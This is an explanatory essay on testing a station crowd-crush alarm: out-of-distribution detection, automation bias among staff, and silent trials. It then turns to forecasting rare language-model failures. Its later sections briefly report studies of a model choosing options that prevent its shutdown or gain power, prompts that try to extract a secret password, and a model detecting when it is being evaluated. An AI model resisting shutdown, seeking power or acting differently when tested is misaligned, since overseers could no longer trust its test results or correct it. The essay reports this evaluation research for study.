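In one test, researchers set the threshold so that networks accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. Networks using uncertainty-based methods also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average. In a similar test with text, they accepted more than 90 per cent of unfamiliar examples.

The obvious ways to detect unfamiliar input have problems too. One measures how uncertain a network is about what it has learned. This uncertainty shrinks as the network gets more familiar data, so the method becomes worse at detecting unfamiliar input. Another adds a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in that category, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer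 to porcupines. Larger networks trained on more varied data did better, but the improvement was slow.

These percentages come from images and text, so they do not show how often a crowd alarm would miss unfamiliar conditions, but the reasoning does apply to crowds. If the vendor trained the alarm to detect unusual crowds using evenings with football fans as examples, it might not detect commuters trapped by a blocked exit.

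*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) offers a more promising approach, in which software compares each forecast of people's paths with what happens next and warns when the pattern of errors changes. This works with any prediction model, though a stricter limit on false alarms delays the warning. It could still fail in a jammed crowd. When people hardly move, a forecast that nobody will move has a tiny error, so the errors might look normal while the pressure on people increases.

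A much simpler check may work better at the station. The screen could show that the alarm is no longer reliable whenever the average density passes 3 people per square metre, an exit closes, or a camera fails. Density alone would trigger this message in about 80 ten-minute periods a year, or between one and two a week. The head count would have to be accurate at 3 people per square metre but not at 8, where counting is much harder.

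An alarm that abstains whenever the platform is crowded can still be useful if it gives staff a message saying so. Without the message, they might take its silence to mean that everything is fine. The message should come with an agreed action, such as sending a supervisor to the platform.

### How people respond to automated advice

According to one administrator, alerts arrived at Prayagraj, but there were too few officers to act on them. Even in a fully staffed control room, people may trust a wrong alert or ignore a correct one, so the company has to test the alarm with the staff who will use it.

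*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. With the most accurate AI predictions, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they did 96 to 120 per cent worse. Some of the misleading predictions were for cases that nurses handled easily without AI.

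Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that some participants also saw explanatory notes on the patient data, but these had very little effect, even when they did not support the wrong prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and participants gave it more weight than everything else on the screen.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

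| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct (per cent) | Suggestion wrong (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Extensive | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The experiment used simulated suggestions, so it measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI. Its figures may not apply to a product in daily use.

People accept some kinds of AI error more readily than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the fair mark was 8, making the 5 too harsh, the teachers' own marks were 22 per cent further from the fair mark if the 5 was attributed to an AI rather than a human colleague. When the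 fair mark was 2, making the 5 too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The railway company should therefore test staff responses to false alarms and to missed dangers separately.

Clinicians also ignore many alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that they overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug interaction warnings across healthcare systems, with a median of 87 per cent. One hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92 per cent of them as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 per cent fewer alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can become a habit after many false alerts, and clinicians then miss the alerts that matter.

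However, a high override rate does not prove that staff are careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that they may have good reasons, such as a duplicate message or a known exception. It recommends also recording response times, the reasons for overrides and any later harm.

A more accurate alarm can make oversight harder. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that when AI rarely fails, the pay needed to keep people checking it carefully rises sharply. Warning people about errors may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that 93 per cent of warned participants later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who were not warned. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did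 not differ significantly.

To test the station's alarm, the company could replay recordings of crowded evenings to staff in a training room and measure how long they take to slow entry. Some teams would work without the alarm, and others would have an alarm that sometimes warns correctly and sometimes misses the danger.

| Situation in the drill | Average time until staff slow entry (minutes) |
| --- | --- |
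| No alarm installed | 4 |
| Alarm warns correctly | 2 |
| Alarm installed but silent | 6 |

If the alarm detects 30 per cent of dangerous periods, as it did on evenings left out of training, the average time with the alarm is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8 minutes, which is longer than without it. The alarm would have to detect more than half of the dangerous periods to save time. The company could not have learned this by testing the software or the staff alone.

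People in a drill expect something to happen, so they probably react faster than they would at the end of a quiet shift, which makes their times best cases. Comparing teams is still useful if the drill makes them all about equally alert. Drills are also slow and expensive, as Morey and colleagues admit of their own method, but the company needs only enough to see whether staff react more slowly when the alarm misses a danger.

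### Running silently and logging near misses

After the drills, the software should run on live video for a year without showing its alerts to the control room. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a crowd alarm.

Hospitals already run silent trials, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patient care. In a British example reported in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the software's findings on chest X-rays. Researchers reviewed the findings afterwards and used the results to choose settings and prepare safety documents. The method has no settled standard yet. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how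 researchers run silent trials and what they measure.

Once staff have acted on an alarm, it can be impossible to tell whether it was false. A silent run avoids this problem because staff never see the alarms, so the alarms cannot change the outcome, though staff may still prevent an accident on their own initiative. But a silent run does not show whether seeing the alarms would improve their decisions, so it cannot replace the drills.

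The company would almost certainly see no fatal crush during the year, so it should log near misses, defined in advance. These could include a passenger falling in a crowd, staff closing a gate early, or the average density passing 4 people per square metre. Staff should record them without knowing what the software reported, because they may look harder for trouble if they know it gave an alarm.

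The software might also detect a real danger while nobody in the control room can see the alert, which is an ethical problem. The company could send the most serious alerts to a safety officer outside the control room, who could intervene. Each intervention would make one outcome harder to interpret, but the log would still contain the alert and its time.

### What the buyer may conclude

Below 3 people per square metre, the alarm gives about two false alarms a week, so the railway company may conclude that it is not much of a nuisance on an ordinary day. It also detected nine of the ten dangerous periods in that range, though ten cases are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely.

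On crowded evenings, the alarm misses most dangerous periods and would probably delay the staff's response. The company knows almost nothing about how the alarm performs above 5 people per square metre. It could buy the software to count passengers and manage everyday queues, with the unreliability message appearing above 3 people per square metre. It should not treat the software as protection against a crush or cut platform staff because of it.

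Even if the alarm had detected all 20 dangerous periods in the dense band, the company would have evidence only about this station with its exits open. It would have to repeat at least part of the test after rebuilding the platform, moving the cameras or installing a new version of the software.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers of language models also need to know about failures too rare to appear in a test, because they may test a model on only a few thousand queries before millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set.

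A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query. A query that the model refuses 100 times may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It measures each query's risk of causing a failure, even if no failure occurs in the test.

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

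ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then takes the ten highest scores and plots them against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. If the points lie close to a straight line, the researchers extend it to larger numbers of queries. On such a line, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the highest probability is 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, which is three quarters of its earlier value. Multiplying by three quarters again gives the next exponent, 2.25, and the one after that is about 1.69.

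| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, including some with only 100 queries, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

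The researchers also tested whether a model would choose options that gave it more power or prevented a shutdown, using up to 90,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had also written the multiple-choice questions, and it might behave differently when carrying out a real task.

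The method comes from the extreme value theory that flood engineers use, and likewise assumes that the tail continues smoothly. It also assumes that the test queries are the same kinds of queries the model will later receive, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ. Their largest forecasts covered sets about a thousand times the size of the test set, and going from thousands of queries to billions is a much longer extrapolation.

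Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* how the forecast can fail. They told a model to keep a password secret and collected prompts that tried to extract it. Only 0.32 per cent of the prompts were of an especially effective kind. A test with 44 prompts usually contained none of that kind, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the small test contained none, the line described only the weaker prompts, and the forecast was too low. No forecasting formula can fix this if the common prompts reveal little about the rare ones.

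Schwarzer and Niekum took real user messages labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This is a narrow measure of harm, but the result shows that the problem is not limited to artificial examples.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. They trained only fairly small models, and they warn that a model may learn to score well without becoming safer. The closest equivalent for crowds is the redesign of Mina, where planners used one-way streets and timetables to keep the crowd in conditions they could predict.

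### Where the comparison stops

A good measurement of a dense crowd stays useful because human bodies will resist compression next year much as they did at Mina in 2006. But developers keep updating AI models, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 language models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially by model and kind of prompt. A safety figure for a language model therefore needs to be reported with the version and type of use, just as a figure for a crowd alarm needs to be reported with a density band.

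Jones and colleagues point out that people who want to misuse a language model can study its refusals and change their queries. Unlike a crowd monitored by an alarm, these people may search for the system's weak points, which makes past queries a poor guide to future ones.

Some AI models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs that the model detected when it was in an evaluation. This makes good test results weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, though it does not prove that the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. Volunteers in a crowd experiment also know they are being tested and may push less as a result, but once they are packed tightly enough, they can no longer control how the crowd moves.

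In one respect, language models are much easier to test than crowds. Researchers can put a model in the same staged emergency thousands of times, which would be unethical with a crowd. They can also make rare failures more frequent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model that produce harmful responses more often, then corrects for the change to estimate how often the original would produce them. Engineers can use this technique, called importance sampling, for crowds only in simulations. For a language model, researchers can calculate the correction from the model itself, without trusting a simulator.

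Staged tests have limits too. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in an evaluation, for instance if a model can act outside the test. Researchers also have to think of the right emergencies to stage.

The research on language models does not show a transition like the one in Pamplona. Schwarzer and Niekum's failed forecasts resulted from a rare kind of input, not a change in how the model works. In both cases, ordinary data predict the extremes poorly. Developers can look for missing kinds of input and add them to the test, whereas crowd researchers need measurements from dense crowds.
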